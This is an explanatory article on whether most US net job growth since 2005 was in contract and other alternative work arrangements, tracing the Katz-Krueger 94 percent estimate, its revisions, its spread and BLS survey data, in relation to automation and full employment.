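# Is Net Job Growth Mostly in Contract and Other Alternative Work? The Evidence and What It Means for Full Employment under Automation

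## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An alternative work arrangement is a job as an independent contractor, an on-call worker, a temporary help agency worker or an employee whom a contract firm supplies to another organisation. In American debates about automation, some people argue that machines have not caused mass unemployment, but that a low unemployment rate is misleading because almost all the new jobs are temporary or contract work. The argument relies on a 2016 estimate by the economists Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger, who attributed 94 percent of net US job growth from 2005 to 2015 to alternative work. Katz and Krueger later revised down the increase in alternative work on which that figure was based.

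Katz told a reporter that all net employment growth since 2005 appeared to have come in alternative work arrangements, according to Splinter's *All net U.S. job growth since 2005 has been in contracting gigs*. Others soon used the finding in broader arguments. A 2016 article on HeraldNet, a Washington state newspaper site, contrasted the growth of contract jobs with a jobless rate of around 5 percent, which is near what economists call full employment, and suggested that this contrast was one cause of that year's electoral revolt. Salon's *A future of shrinking jobs* (2017) cited the 94 percent figure in an argument about machines that replace workers' brains as well as their bodies. An advocate writing in Common Dreams (2018) used it to argue that "jobs for all" was a fantasy, at least if the jobs had to support a family.

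The fullest version of the claim came from Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination on a promise of a monthly payment to every American adult. In an interview for Next Big Idea Club's *Andrew Yang Wants to Give You $1,000 per Month. Here’s Why*, he said that the country had "blasted away" four million manufacturing jobs and was now doing the same to retail, call centre and fast food jobs. He objected that the unemployment rate, then 3.5 percent, leaves out people who give up looking for work. He also said that 94 percent of new jobs are temp, gig or contract jobs, often without health benefits "or a path forward", and that the rate doesn't reflect this. On PBS he called the rate "a very, very misleading statistic".

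The argument has four premises:

1. Most net job growth is in alternative work.
2. Automation is the reason.
3. Such work is worse than a regular job, or the people doing it would rather have a regular job.
4. A low unemployment rate therefore does not show full employment.

These claims can be true or false independently of one another. An opinion article in Counterpunch magazine, as summarized in OnTheIssues' *Andrew Yang on Jobs*, agreed with Yang that most workers had done badly for four decades but found no evidence that automation was the main cause. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER) presented the 94 percent figure as a possible sign of weakness or of changing times. If the people in alternative work mostly like it, its growth, however fast, is not a reason to doubt the unemployment rate.

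### The four arrangements

Much of the US evidence comes from the Contingent Work Supplement, a set of extra questions that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) occasionally attaches to the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. Four groups count as alternative in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions About Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements July 2023*:

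- Independent contractors find customers and sell services on their own account. A freelance writer who pitches articles to magazines is one. Consultants belong here too.
- On-call workers report to work only when an employer calls them, though the call may cover several days in a row. A substitute teacher who checks each morning whether a school needs her is an on-call worker.
- Temporary help agency workers get their pay from an agency that places them with client firms. A staffing company might send someone to cover for an accountant on maternity leave.
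- Contract-firm workers are employees of a company that supplies workers or their services to another organisation, usually at that client's site. The standard example is a security guard whose employer posts him at the same client's building every day.

Independent contractors are by far the largest group, so the total depends heavily on who gets that label. Three surgeons who do the same operations could be classified in three different ways. The first has a private practice. Because she is self-employed, the survey asks whether she is self-employed "as an independent contractor, independent consultant, freelance worker, or something else", with shop and restaurant owners as the examples of something else. If she thinks of her practice as a business, she will probably choose that last option and not be counted in alternative work. The second has no practice and bills hospitals for each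 operation. She may well call herself an independent contractor, which puts her in the same category as a freelance writer. The third is on the payroll of a medical staffing company that assigns her to one hospital, so she is a contract-firm worker.

The guard may have a permanent contract, a steady wage and a pension, and he still counts as an alternative worker, because the category depends on who employs him and where he works. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements Technical Note* includes him if his employer contracts out its workers or their services, he usually serves only one customer, and he usually works at that customer's site. If his employer starts rotating him among five buildings with different owners, he drops out of the category, even if his pay and security stay the same. Staff at law firms and advertising agencies are not counted,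 even though their employers also sell services under contract. The temporary help category, however, includes the agencies' own permanent office staff.

### Contingent, part-time and platform work

News accounts of the 94 percent figure often call the jobs temporary, but alternative work is not necessarily temporary. A contingent job is one that is temporary or that the worker does not expect to last, whatever its legal form. An alternative arrangement is defined by the relation between worker and employer, so a job can be one, both or neither. The guard with a permanent post has an alternative arrangement but not a contingent job. A shop assistant hired directly by a store for the holiday season has a contingent job but not an alternative arrangement. A worker sent by an agency to a car plant until a shortage of cars ends has both. A student who waits tables for the summer and then returns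 to college has neither, because the restaurant would have kept her and will replace her.

For independent contractors, the Bureau instead uses a time limit, counting their work as contingent only if they have done it for a year or less and expect to stop within another year. Someone who has freelanced for ten years and does not know where next month's income will come from is not counted as contingent, so a low contingent rate does not prove that work is secure.

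Part-time work means usually working less than 35 hours a week, whatever the work arrangement. Many part-timers have ordinary, lasting jobs with a single employer, while some contractors work sixty hours a week.

Platform work is paid tasks that people get through an app or website that matches them with customers, such as Uber for rides or Upwork for freelance projects. It overlaps with independent contracting because platform companies generally treat their workers as contractors. But a programmer who finds year-long contracts through old colleagues is a contractor and not a platform worker. Yang's phrase "temp, gig, or contract" combines these categories, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has no official definition of the gig economy that would separate them. The bureau's *Contingent jobs and alternative work arrangements* (2024) acknowledges that the questions it first used to count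 app-based work, in 2017, did not work as intended. The bureau replaced them in 2023.

### Net growth, gross growth and side jobs

Net job growth is the change in the number of employed people between two dates. Gross growth counts every job created in that period, including those that replaced lost jobs. The difference greatly affects how to interpret a figure like 94 percent.

Suppose an economy employs 100 people, 90 in regular jobs and 10 in alternative ones. Over ten years it loses 30 regular jobs and gains 31, and it loses 5 alternative jobs and gains 14. It now employs 110 people, and alternative work accounts for 9 of the 10 added jobs, or 90 percent of net growth. Yet only 14 of the 45 jobs created were alternative, a bit under a third, and 91 of the 110 people have regular jobs. When Yang says that 94 percent of "new jobs" are gig or contract jobs, the statistic is a share of net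 growth, but a listener will naturally take it as a share of gross job creation, the chance that the next job on offer is a contract job.

A share of net growth is sensitive to small errors because its denominator is small. If a survey wrongly placed two of those 110 people in the alternative group, the correct share would be 70 percent instead of 90. The share can also exceed 100 percent. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses census data on American firms to show that between 1982 and 1998, firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms shrank on balance and total net growth averaged 1.80 million. New firms therefore supplied about 154 percent of net job growth, which is correct but doesn't measure how many people worked for them. The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR) similarly objects that so many sectors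 lost jobs from 2005 to 2015 that any growing one, such as health care, would have accounted for most of the net gain.

Net figures also include jobs that only change category. If a hospital transfers its 20 cleaners to a contract firm and they keep doing the same work, regular employment falls by 20 and alternative employment rises by 20, although no job is created.

A person's main job is the one in which they usually work the most hours, and any other is a second or side job. A nurse who works for a hospital during the week and drives for Uber at weekends counts as one employed person with a regular main job. Through 2017 the supplement covered only main jobs, so it would have missed her driving. Fortune (2018) pointed out this limit when reporting the 2017 results. The July 2023 survey added questions about second jobs and would pick up her driving. But her driving does not add to net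 job growth, because she already had a job, so side work could spread widely without making the claim any truer. If she leaves the hospital to drive full time, total employment still does not change, but alternative work gains one worker and regular work loses one.

### How automation changes jobs without reducing their number

A job is usually a bundle of tasks, and machines take over tasks more often than whole jobs. Suppose an AI system starts to answer routine customer questions at a software company, so the company needs fewer staff hours for each answer. Economists call this displacement. But support is now cheaper, and if lower prices bring in more customers, demand grows for the tasks that people still do, such as handling awkward cases and checking the system's answers. The same technology may also make it worthwhile to build new products, which bring tasks of their own. Acemoglu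 and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use the term "reinstatement effect" for the return of labour through new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. In their framework, automation always lowers labour's share of income and may lower demand for labour, while new tasks raise both. Total employment can hold steady or grow if the gains offset the displacement, even though many people end up in different work.

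Historical evidence gives this account considerable support but does not guarantee it. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, traced eight decades of job titles in the US census and found that most current employment is in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that over the three decades before their paper, displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, and reinstatement had weakened.

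Timing is also a problem, because job losses inside existing firms appear promptly in payroll statistics, whereas new activities take years to build up. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a sudden gain in AI efficiency cuts hired hours by 4.6 percent at once. The same gain spread over seven years produces a dip of only a quarter of a percent, and hours recover after about seven years. Their data on American job flows up to early 2026 show no relation between an industry's exposure to language models and its job creation or losses. They concede that their model predicts this result, but that it would also appear if language models had no effect on jobs.

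Other early evidence is mixed. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), on European workplaces, found no detectable effect of generative AI on the tasks that workers reported losing or gaining. The evidence collected in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) shows displacement more clearly, mainly among the young. One study found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 percent relative to firms that did not, with no change for senior staff. Because the study compares firms, it does not measure how many of those juniors found work elsewhere.

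None of this settles what legal form the new work takes. A displaced support worker might join another company's payroll or go freelance. We can expect some self-employment early on, because founders often work for themselves before they can hire anyone. But that would be a stage in the growth of new firms. Showing that automation causes contract work would require evidence about work arrangements as well as tasks.

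### Full employment and a low unemployment rate

Full employment is a state in which nearly everyone who wants work at going wages has it. The unemployment rate is the usual proxy for it, but it is a narrower measure. To count as unemployed, a person must generally be without work, be available for it, and have looked for it in the past four weeks. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is the employed and the unemployed combined.

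The unemployment rate can therefore fall without anyone finding a job. It was 4.0 percent in November 2026, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Over that year, the number of unemployed people fell by about 913,000, but the number of employed people also fell, by about 123,000. The labour force shrank by roughly a million, and the rate does not show how many of those people were content to retire and how many gave up looking for work. Some 5.5 million people outside the labour force said they wanted a job.

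Economists disagreed about the November jobs report. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics judged the economy to be at or very near full employment, with few idle people left to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak". If AI slows hiring instead of causing layoffs, as *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests it may be doing, the unemployment rate could stay low for some time, because a graduate who never gets an offer and stops looking does not count as unemployed.

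So there are reasons to doubt the unemployment rate that don't depend on contract work or the 94 percent figure. The doubt matters for policy. Yang wanted cash payments because he thought jobs were disappearing. In *On AI*, Gene Sperling (2026), a former White House economic adviser, argues instead that full employment is the proper goal of AI policy, partly because it helps workers win a share of productivity gains. He objects that a universal income would accept permanently higher joblessness.

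Alternative work counts as employment because the definition includes anyone who did any work for pay or profit in the survey week. A freelancer with one small commission therefore counts the same as a salaried engineer. That is right if she wanted only the one commission, but she also counts as employed if she took it because no one offered her the staff job she wanted. In that case, the unemployment rate does not reflect the problem Yang was complaining about.

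## The 2015 survey behind the 94 percent figure

In 2015 there was no recent count of Americans in alternative work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had last run its Contingent Work Supplement in February 2005 and had neither the money nor any plans for another. Katz and Krueger ran their own survey with funding from Princeton University, which they describe in *The Rise and Nature of Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2016). The 94 percent figure comes from comparing their 2015 answers with those the government collected in 2005. Most of the problems later found in that figure came from differences between the two surveys.

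### How the survey worked

Katz and Krueger hired RAND, a non-profit research organisation, to survey its American Life Panel, a standing group of people who answer surveys online. RAND had recruited the panel from several sources, including an internet panel at the University of Michigan, calls to random telephone numbers and referrals from existing members. Between 19 October and 4 November 2015, RAND invited 6,028 panel members to take the survey, and 3,850 completed it. The results are based on the 2,194 of them who had worked in the week the survey covered, compared with almost 43,000 workers in the government's 2005 supplement.

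Most of the questions came from the government's supplement and, like it, were about the main job. But Katz and Krueger changed the question on independent contractors. In the government's version, a surgeon with her own practice can answer "something else" and not be counted as an independent contractor. RAND instead asked everyone a single question, whether they had been working or self-employed in the past week as an independent contractor, consultant or freelancer, meaning someone who finds customers on their own to provide a product or service. The surgeon might well say yes to that. Katz and Krueger don't estimate how many people like her did.

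People who join an online panel differ from the workforce at large. In the raw sample, 49 percent of workers had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36 percent in the Current Population Survey. Researchers usually correct for such differences by weighting the answers, so that people from underrepresented groups count for more and people from overrepresented groups count for less. RAND supplied weights for age, sex, race, education and household income. Even with those weights, 11.6 percent of the sample was self-employed, compared with 9.6 percent in the October 2015 Current Population Survey. Katz and Krueger therefore reduced the weight of the self-employed until the two percentages matched.

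The estimated share of workers in alternative arrangements was 20.5 percent without weights, 17.2 percent with RAND's weights and 15.8 percent after the adjustment for self-employment. Katz and Krueger used 15.8 percent as their main estimate.

### What Katz and Krueger found

The comparable share in the 2005 supplement was 10.7 percent, so alternative work seemed to have grown by nearly half in a decade. All four groups grew as a share of workers. Independent contractors went from 6.9 to 8.4 percent, on-call workers from 1.7 to 2.6 percent and temporary help agency workers from 0.9 to 1.6 percent. The share of contract-firm workers more than doubled, from 1.4 to 3.1 percent. Uber and similar companies explained little of the growth, since only about 0.5 percent of workers found customers through an online intermediary.

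Manufacturing, which Yang put at the centre of his case about automation, had only 6 percent of all alternative workers in 2015, although the share of manufacturing workers in alternative work had risen from 4 to 11 percent. Education and health care had more than a fifth of them. The share of women in alternative work nearly doubled, from 8.9 to 17.0 percent. Among people aged 55 to 75 the share rose from 15.1 to 23.9 percent, but among those under 25 it did not rise.

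Whether such work was worse than a regular job depended on the arrangement. Independent contractors earned about 18 percent more per hour than employees with similar characteristics in similar occupations, but about 28 percent less per week because they worked fewer hours. About 84 percent preferred working for themselves. Among temporary help agency workers in temporary jobs, 77 percent wanted a permanent one, though the sample included only 18 such workers. The government's earlier, much larger surveys had found much the same pattern.

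### How a rise of 5 points becomes 94 percent

The survey measured the share of workers in alternative arrangements at one date. To calculate how much of net job growth came from these arrangements, we need that share at two dates, the number of people employed at the start (E₀), and the growth in that number (G). From February 2005 to November 2015, employment rose by 9.1 million (G) from 140.4 million (E₀).

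Let a₀ and a₁ be the shares in alternative work at the start and the end. The number of alternative workers goes from a₀ × E₀ to a₁ × (E₀ + G), so it increases by (a₁ − a₀) × E₀ + a₁ × G. Dividing by G gives:

**share of net growth = a₁ + (a₁ − a₀) × E₀/G**

The first term is the share of job growth that alternative work would account for if the added workers had the same mix of arrangements as everyone else in 2015. The second term captures the shift toward alternative work among the 140.4 million jobs the economy started with. It is the increase in alternative work's share multiplied by the ratio of starting employment to job growth, which was 15.4. Alternative work's share rose from 10.7 to 15.8 percent, so the result is 0.158 + 0.051 × 15.4, or about 94 percent. The number of people in alternative work grew by 8.6 million, from about 15.0 to 23.6 million, out of a total increase of 9.1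 million.

The first draft, dated 29 March 2016, made a stronger claim. Katz and Krueger put the 2005 share at 10.1 percent. With that share the formula gives about 104 percent, so they wrote that "all" of the net growth appeared to have occurred in alternative work and that regular jobs had slightly declined, by 0.4 million. The baseline later changed mainly because of contract-firm workers. The first draft put them at 0.6 percent of the 2005 workforce, which matches the government's narrow definition, limited to people who usually work at a single client's site. The 2015 question had no such limit. In later versions Katz and Krueger removed the limit for 2005 as well. The contract-firm share rose to 1.4 percent, and the total rose to 10.7 percent.

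So a correction of 0.6 of a percentage point to the 2005 share moved the headline from "all" to 94 percent. The result is this sensitive because employment grew slowly over the decade. One percent of the 2005 workforce is 1.4 million people, and net growth was only 9.1 million, so each extra point in the rise adds about 15 points to the result, or 16 if the extra point is in the 2015 share, which also enters the formula's first term. Had employment grown by 20 million, the same rise in the share of alternative work would have accounted for 52 percent of net growth.

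The small sample alone is a serious problem for the 94 percent figure. Even if RAND had drawn its 2,194 workers at random, the usual margin of error on the 15.8 percent share of workers in alternative work would be about 1.5 points either way, which becomes about 25 points either way on the share of net growth. The real uncertainty is larger because the panel was not a random sample and the weights add noise. With RAND's original weights, which put the share of workers at 17.2 percent, alternative work would have supplied 117 percent of net growth.

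### The reanalysis

The Bureau of Labor Statistics later got funding for another supplement, ran it in May 2017 and published the results in June 2018, after a journal had accepted Katz and Krueger's paper. On definitions close to theirs, the new survey found 10.5 percent of workers in alternative arrangements, 5.3 percentage points below their figure for 2015. Katz and Krueger reexamined their data to explain the gap and added a first account to the final draft of their paper in October 2018. Their fuller account, *Understanding Trends in Alternative Work Arrangements in the United States* (2019), traced just over 4 of the 5.3 points to specific causes.

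The largest problem was the number of people in the panel with more than one job. They made up 13.1 percent of workers in the weighted sample, against 5.2 percent in the Current Population Survey for the same month. Katz and Krueger had called this a concern in the first draft, but had checked its effect only on contract-firm workers. In their tables, a third of the alternative workers had more than one job. That implies that about 40 percent of multiple jobholders had an alternative main job, compared with about 12 percent of people with a single job, so having too many multiple jobholders in the sample inflated the total. When Katz and Krueger cut the weight of multiple jobholders to match the government's 5.2 percent, the share in alternative work fell from 15.8 to 13.7 percent.

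This correction may go too far, because the government probably undercounts second jobs. Katz and Krueger tested the government's question on 2,291 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and 39 percent said they had more than one job or business in the previous week. When the researchers then asked about gigs and other small paid jobs, 61 percent of the rest acknowledged leaving some out. The experiment deliberately recruited many people with casual work, so its percentages don't apply to the whole workforce. But if the true national rate of multiple jobholding is well above 5.2 percent, 13.7 percent is somewhat too low.

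Another cause was that the government's interviewers let one member of a household answer for the others, while RAND accepted only people's answers about themselves. About half of the answers in the government's supplement come from such proxies. A man may know that his wife works at a hospital without knowing that a staffing company pays her. In the 2017 supplement, 11.8 percent of people who answered for themselves were in alternative work, compared with 8.9 percent of those for whom someone else answered. Proxy answers could therefore lower the government's total by about 1.5 points.

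Katz and Krueger acknowledge that people who answer for themselves may really be in alternative work more often, because a freelancer who works at home is more likely to be there when the interviewer calls. If so, the difference needs little or no correction. The gap remained when they compared people of the same education, experience, race and sex, but none of those controls measures who works at home.

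The unemployment rate also fell between the two surveys, from 5.0 percent in the autumn of 2015 to 4.3 percent in May 2017. When regular jobs are scarce, more people may settle for alternative ones, and Katz and Krueger had found in a 2017 paper that people are much more likely to move into such work after a spell of unemployment. Across the government's six supplements from 1995 to 2017, each extra point of unemployment was associated with about 0.9 of a point more alternative work, so higher unemployment in 2015 could account for 0.6 of a point of the gap between the surveys. Unlike the other two adjustments, this one reflects a real difference in how people worked. It also does not reduce the rise since 2005, because unemployment was higher in 2005, at 5.4 percent.

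After these adjustments, Katz and Krueger concluded that alternative work had grown by 1 to 2 percentage points between 2005 and 2015, down from the 5 they had originally reported. A comparison of the two surveys supports the upper part of that range. Among people who answered the government's 2005 survey for themselves, 11.8 percent were in alternative work. The 2015 panel's figure, after the correction for multiple jobs, was 13.7 percent, which is 1.9 points higher.

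There are also reasons to favour the lower part of the range. The panel and the government's survey disagreed most about older workers. Even after the reweighting, 21.5 percent of those aged 55 to 75 in the panel were in alternative work, compared with 14.4 percent in the 2017 supplement, and Katz and Krueger suspect that internet panels represent older Americans especially badly. They also fitted a trend to the six government surveys. After allowing for unemployment, it rises by only 0.06 points a year, or about 0.6 points over a decade, although six surveys are very few for estimating a trend. Katz and Krueger also cite work by Katharine Abraham and colleagues using the General Social Survey, in which alternative work on a similar definition rose from 19.2 percent of employment in 2002 to 20.4 percent in 2014. The level is much higher, but the rise of 1.2 points fits the revised estimate.

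Katz and Krueger did not publish a new share of net growth to replace the 94 percent. Putting their revised rise into the formula gives roughly 27 to 44 percent. The table shows how the result depends on the two shares. The third row uses a 2005 share of 10.8 percent because the reanalysis covered only workers aged 18 and over.

| Estimate | Share in 2005 (%) | Share in 2015 (%) | Alternative work as a share of net growth (%) |
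|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, March 2016 | 10.1 | 15.8 | 104 |
| Working paper, September 2016 | 10.7 | 15.8 | 94 |
| After reweighting for multiple jobs | 10.8 | 13.7 | 58 |
| Rise of 2 points | 10.7 | 12.7 | 44 |
| Rise of 1 point | 10.7 | 11.7 | 27 |
| No change in the share | 10.7 | 10.7 | 11 |

*The last column is calculated with the formula above. Katz and Krueger published only the 94 percent and the claim of "all".*

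On the revised figures, alternative work gained between 2.5 and 4 million workers and regular jobs between 5 and 6.6 million, so most net growth was in regular jobs. Alternative work still supplied at least a quarter of the growth, though it made up only about a tenth of the workforce. That is a notable change in the labour market, but it doesn't support the claim that almost every added job was contract or temporary.

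### How the figure spread

Krueger, who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, was explaining the paper on national radio within days of the first draft. In an interview that the public radio station HPPR (2016) carried on 1 April, he said that "basically all of the net employment creation" of the decade had been in alternative work. He also stressed that online gig work was only about half a percent of employment. A Financial Advisor columnist who had written several pieces debunking inflated claims about the gig economy told readers that this data was "for real".

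The 94 percent version followed in the autumn, after Katz and Krueger had revised the baseline. It appeared in the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary *Explaining the Growth of the Alternative Workforce* (2016), right after the researchers' warning that their results were suggestive rather than conclusive because the samples were small. The World Economic Forum (2016) republished the summary in December.

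As other writers repeated the number, its meaning changed. HR Dive, a trade publication for personnel managers, correctly gave 94 percent as a share of net job growth, but it also said that most jobs created since 2005 were temporary, and alternative work is not always temporary. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Economics* described alternative work as "responsible for" 94 percent of total job growth, which makes an accounting result sound like a cause.

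The financial blog ZeroHedge went furthest, announcing in December 2016 that 94 percent of all new jobs under Obama had been part-time. Katz and Krueger called this claim "particularly inaccurate" in the final draft of their paper. More than half of the alternative workers in their sample worked 35 hours or more a week across all their jobs. The decade they studied also began almost four years before Obama took office, and they had said in the first draft that they could not tell whether the shift came before, during or after the recession of 2007 to 2009.

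In 2018, the journalist Doug Henwood argued that the sample was small and unrepresentative, as Jacobin's *Just How Precarious Is the US Economy?* (2019) recounts. That year, Katz and Krueger changed their paper's abstract to say that alternative work rose to "possibly as high as 15.8 percent", and in the text they gave a range of 12.6 to 15.8 percent. They also removed the calculation of net growth, and the 94 percent figure appears in the final version only in the rebuttal of ZeroHedge.

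People still kept citing the 94 percent figure. The Common Dreams article that called "jobs for all" a fantasy came out in June 2018, eleven days after the government published its new survey. Its author knew that even progressive writers were challenging reports of a gig economy, but replied that they were missing the point because full-time jobs without a living wage or benefits were no better. The article cited the 94 percent figure even though this argument is about pay and needs no evidence about contract work. Jacobin's writer suggested that one reason the idea of a gig economy persists is that precarious work feels widespread to people who use Uber, Airbnb and TaskRabbit themselves, regardless of the numbers.

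Yang used the figure after Katz and Krueger had abandoned the estimate behind it. In an August 2019 interview with *The Atlantic*, which OnTheIssues quotes, he said that 94 percent of "the new jobs created in the U.S." were "gig, temporary, or contractor jobs at this point". Katz and Krueger had estimated a share of net job growth, not of new jobs, and they had no data for 2019. Yang was arguing that Americans still act as if a job came with benefits and a retirement. That complaint may be fair for many workers, but the 94 percent figure doesn't measure how many.

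The first draft is also still in circulation. In July 2025 the personal finance site Money with Katie uploaded a copy with the 10.1 percent baseline and the claim that all net job growth had been in alternative work. Yang has continued to warn about automation, telling Fortune (2026) in February that AI would displace marketers, coders, lawyers and call centre workers, and that the "AI job apocalypse" was already underway.

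## What the US government's own survey shows

When Andrew Yang repeated the 94 percent figure in 2019, the government had already published a count that contradicted it. In the Contingent Work Supplement, alternative work made up a slightly smaller share of employment in 2017 than in 2005, and the share was about the same in 2023. Regular jobs supplied well over 90 percent of net job growth from 2005 to 2023. The best argument against these numbers is that the survey misses many contractors. It very probably does, but that would help the 94 percent claim only if the survey misses more of them now than it did in 2005.

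### How the survey works

The supplement adds about three minutes to a household's interview for the Current Population Survey, which the Census Bureau conducts each month. About 60,000 households are eligible, and interviewers reach about 48,000 of them by telephone or in person, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for Contingent Work Supplement to the Current Population Survey*. The 48,000 figure may be too high, because the bureau reports an average response rate of about 67 percent for 2025 in the statistical part of the same document, which would mean closer to 40,000 households. Even so, the sample is far larger than Katz and Krueger's.

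The questions on work arrangements cover the previous week and go to employed people aged 16 and over, except unpaid family workers. People get different questions depending on whether an earlier answer in the monthly survey classified them as employees or self-employed. The self-employed get a question that separates contractors from people like shop owners. Employees are asked whether they were working last week as "an independent contractor, an independent consultant, or a freelance worker", and only they are asked about on-call work.

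The Bureau of Labor Statistics ran the supplement in February of 1995, 1997, 1999, 2001 and 2005. The Labor Department's Chief Evaluation Office sponsored the next round in May 2017, and another followed in July 2023. A round now costs about $1 million.

### The series from 1995 to 2023

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has published the share of workers in each arrangement for all seven rounds. The table shows these shares as percentages of employed people, counting only main jobs.

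| Round | Independent contractors | On-call workers | Temporary help agency workers | Contract-firm workers | All four | Contingent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1995 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 4.9 |
| February 1997 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 9.9 | 4.4 |
| February 1999 | 6.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.3 | 4.3 |
| February 2001 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.4 | 4.0 |
| February 2005 | 7.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10.7 | 4.1 |
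| May 2017 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 10.1 | 3.8 |
| July 2023 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 |

*"All four" adds up the four shares, except in 2023, where it counts people in two arrangements only once. Contingent jobs overlap with the other columns.*

The total stayed between 9.3 and 10.7 percent for 28 years. It peaked in 2005, the year from which Katz and Krueger measured growth, so starting there gives the least support to the idea that alternative work is spreading. From its low in 1999, the total rose 0.8 of a percentage point over 24 years. Katz and Krueger also used 10.7 percent for 2005, but the match is a coincidence, because they counted more contract-firm workers and fewer independent contractors than the bureau did.

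In 2023, the four groups totaled 16.3 million of the 161.9 million people employed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contingent and Alternative Employment Arrangements* (2024), independent contractors rose from 6.9 percent of workers in 2017 to 7.4 percent in 2023, or 11.9 million people, which returned them to their 2005 share. On-call workers stayed at 1.7 percent, or 2.8 million. Temporary help agency workers fell from 0.9 to 0.6 percent, or 945,000. Contract-firm workers numbered 862,000, or 0.5 percent, which the bureau treats as about the same share as in 2017.

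The last column is relevant to the news stories that described the 94 percent as temporary jobs. Contingent jobs made up 4.9 percent of employment in 1995 and 4.3 percent in 2023, and they accounted for about 5 percent of net job growth between 2005 and 2023. About one in ten alternative workers held a contingent job in 2023, although the bureau's strict time limit for contractors lowers that figure. The share was 55 percent among agency workers, 23 percent among contract-firm workers, 17 percent among on-call workers and 4 percent among independent contractors.

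### How much of net job growth was alternative work

The formula that gives 94 percent from Katz and Krueger's shares can also be applied to the government's. Employment in the supplement rose from 139.0 million in February 2005 to 153.3 million in May 2017, a gain of 14.4 million, so starting employment was 9.7 times job growth. The share of workers in alternative work fell by 0.6 points, from 10.7 to 10.1 percent. Alternative work therefore accounted for 0.101 − 0.006 × 9.7 of net job growth, or a little over 4 percent. From 2017 to 2023 the share did not change, so alternative work accounted for about one net new job in ten, the same as its share of the workforce.

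Employment in 2017 was 18 times the job growth from 2017 to 2023, so an error of a tenth of a point in the rise in alternative work's share of employment shifts its share of job growth by nearly 2 points. The table uses head counts to avoid the error from rounded shares. The 2005 counts come from a bureau table, *Employed workers with alternative and traditional work arrangements by selected characteristics*. All figures except the last row are in thousands.

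| | February 2005 | May 2017 | July 2023 | Change 2005–2017 | Change 2017–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent contractors | 10,342 | 10,614 | 11,904 | +272 | +1,290 |
| On-call workers | 2,454 | 2,579 | 2,771 | +125 | +192 |
| Temporary help agency workers | 1,217 | 1,356 | 945 | +139 | −411 |
| Contract-firm workers | 813 | 933 | 862 | +120 | −71 |
| All four | 14,826 | 15,482 | 16,482 | +656 | +1,000 |
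| All employed people | 138,952 | 153,331 | 161,878 | +14,379 | +8,547 |
| Alternative work as a share of net growth | | | | 4.6% | 11.7% |

Over the whole period, the number of people in alternative work grew by about 1.7 million, or 7.2 percent of the 22.9 million net growth in employment. Independent contractors made up almost all of the increase in alternative work, most of which came after 2017. From 2017 to 2023, contractors accounted for 15 percent of net employment growth, twice their share of the workforce. The number of agency workers fell by 411,000 over the same years.

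Another method starts from regular jobs, which grew from 123.8 million to 145.5 million. That is 94.6 percent of net growth, leaving 5.4 percent for everything else. The two methods differ for small reasons. The 2005 total includes day labourers, whom the bureau classed as alternative workers but did not show separately, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent distribution of employed persons by age, sex, and alternative work arrangements*. The bureau had dropped the question about them by 2023. In 2023, adding up the four groups counts about 140,000 people twice, because they were both on call and working for a contract firm.

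Sampling error matters more than either of these. If each round had been a simple random sample of 43,000 workers, about the size of the 2005 round, the usual margin of error would be about 4 points either way on the 4.6 percent and about 7 points on the 11.7 percent. The real margins are somewhat wider, because the survey interviews whole households, whose members are often alike. So we cannot tell from the survey whether alternative work supplied 5 or 15 percent of net growth after 2017. We can rule out anything near 94 percent, provided that the survey counts the right people.

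### Seasons and the state of the economy

The survey rounds took place in February until 2005, then in May, and then in July. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says it does not know how alternative work varies over the year, and gives the example of substitute teachers, who may have no work in summer. A July round could therefore undercount on-call workers, or pick up summer freelancers whom a February round would have missed.

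Total employment is normally higher in July than in February, so part of the 22.9 million increase is summer work, not lasting growth. Katz and Krueger started from 140.4 million employed people in February 2005, about 1.4 million more than the supplement counted, mostly because their figure is seasonally adjusted. With their starting point, alternative work supplied about 4 percent of net growth from 2005 to 2017 instead of 4.6 percent, so this correction makes little difference.

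The fall in unemployment between the 2005 and 2017 rounds matters more. Katz and Krueger's estimate of how alternative work varies with unemployment implies that the stronger job market lowered the share of workers in alternative arrangements in 2017 by about 1 percentage point, hiding a slight underlying rise. With that point added back, alternative work accounts for about 15 percent of net job growth. For it to account for 94 percent, about 18.5 percent of workers would have had to be in alternative arrangements in 2017, rather than the 10.1 percent the survey found.

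### Contractors whom the survey counts as employees

One well-designed study implies a total close to that 18.5 percent. Katharine Abraham, Brad Hershbein and colleagues (2023), in *The Independent Contractor Workforce*, suspected that surveys count many contractors as employees because the contractors tell interviewers they work for an employer. They held focus groups to hear how self-employed contractors talk about their work, then designed a large telephone survey. When people said they worked for an employer, interviewers asked further questions to find out whether they were employees or independent contractors on that job. Interviewers also asked about small amounts of work that people tend to leave out.

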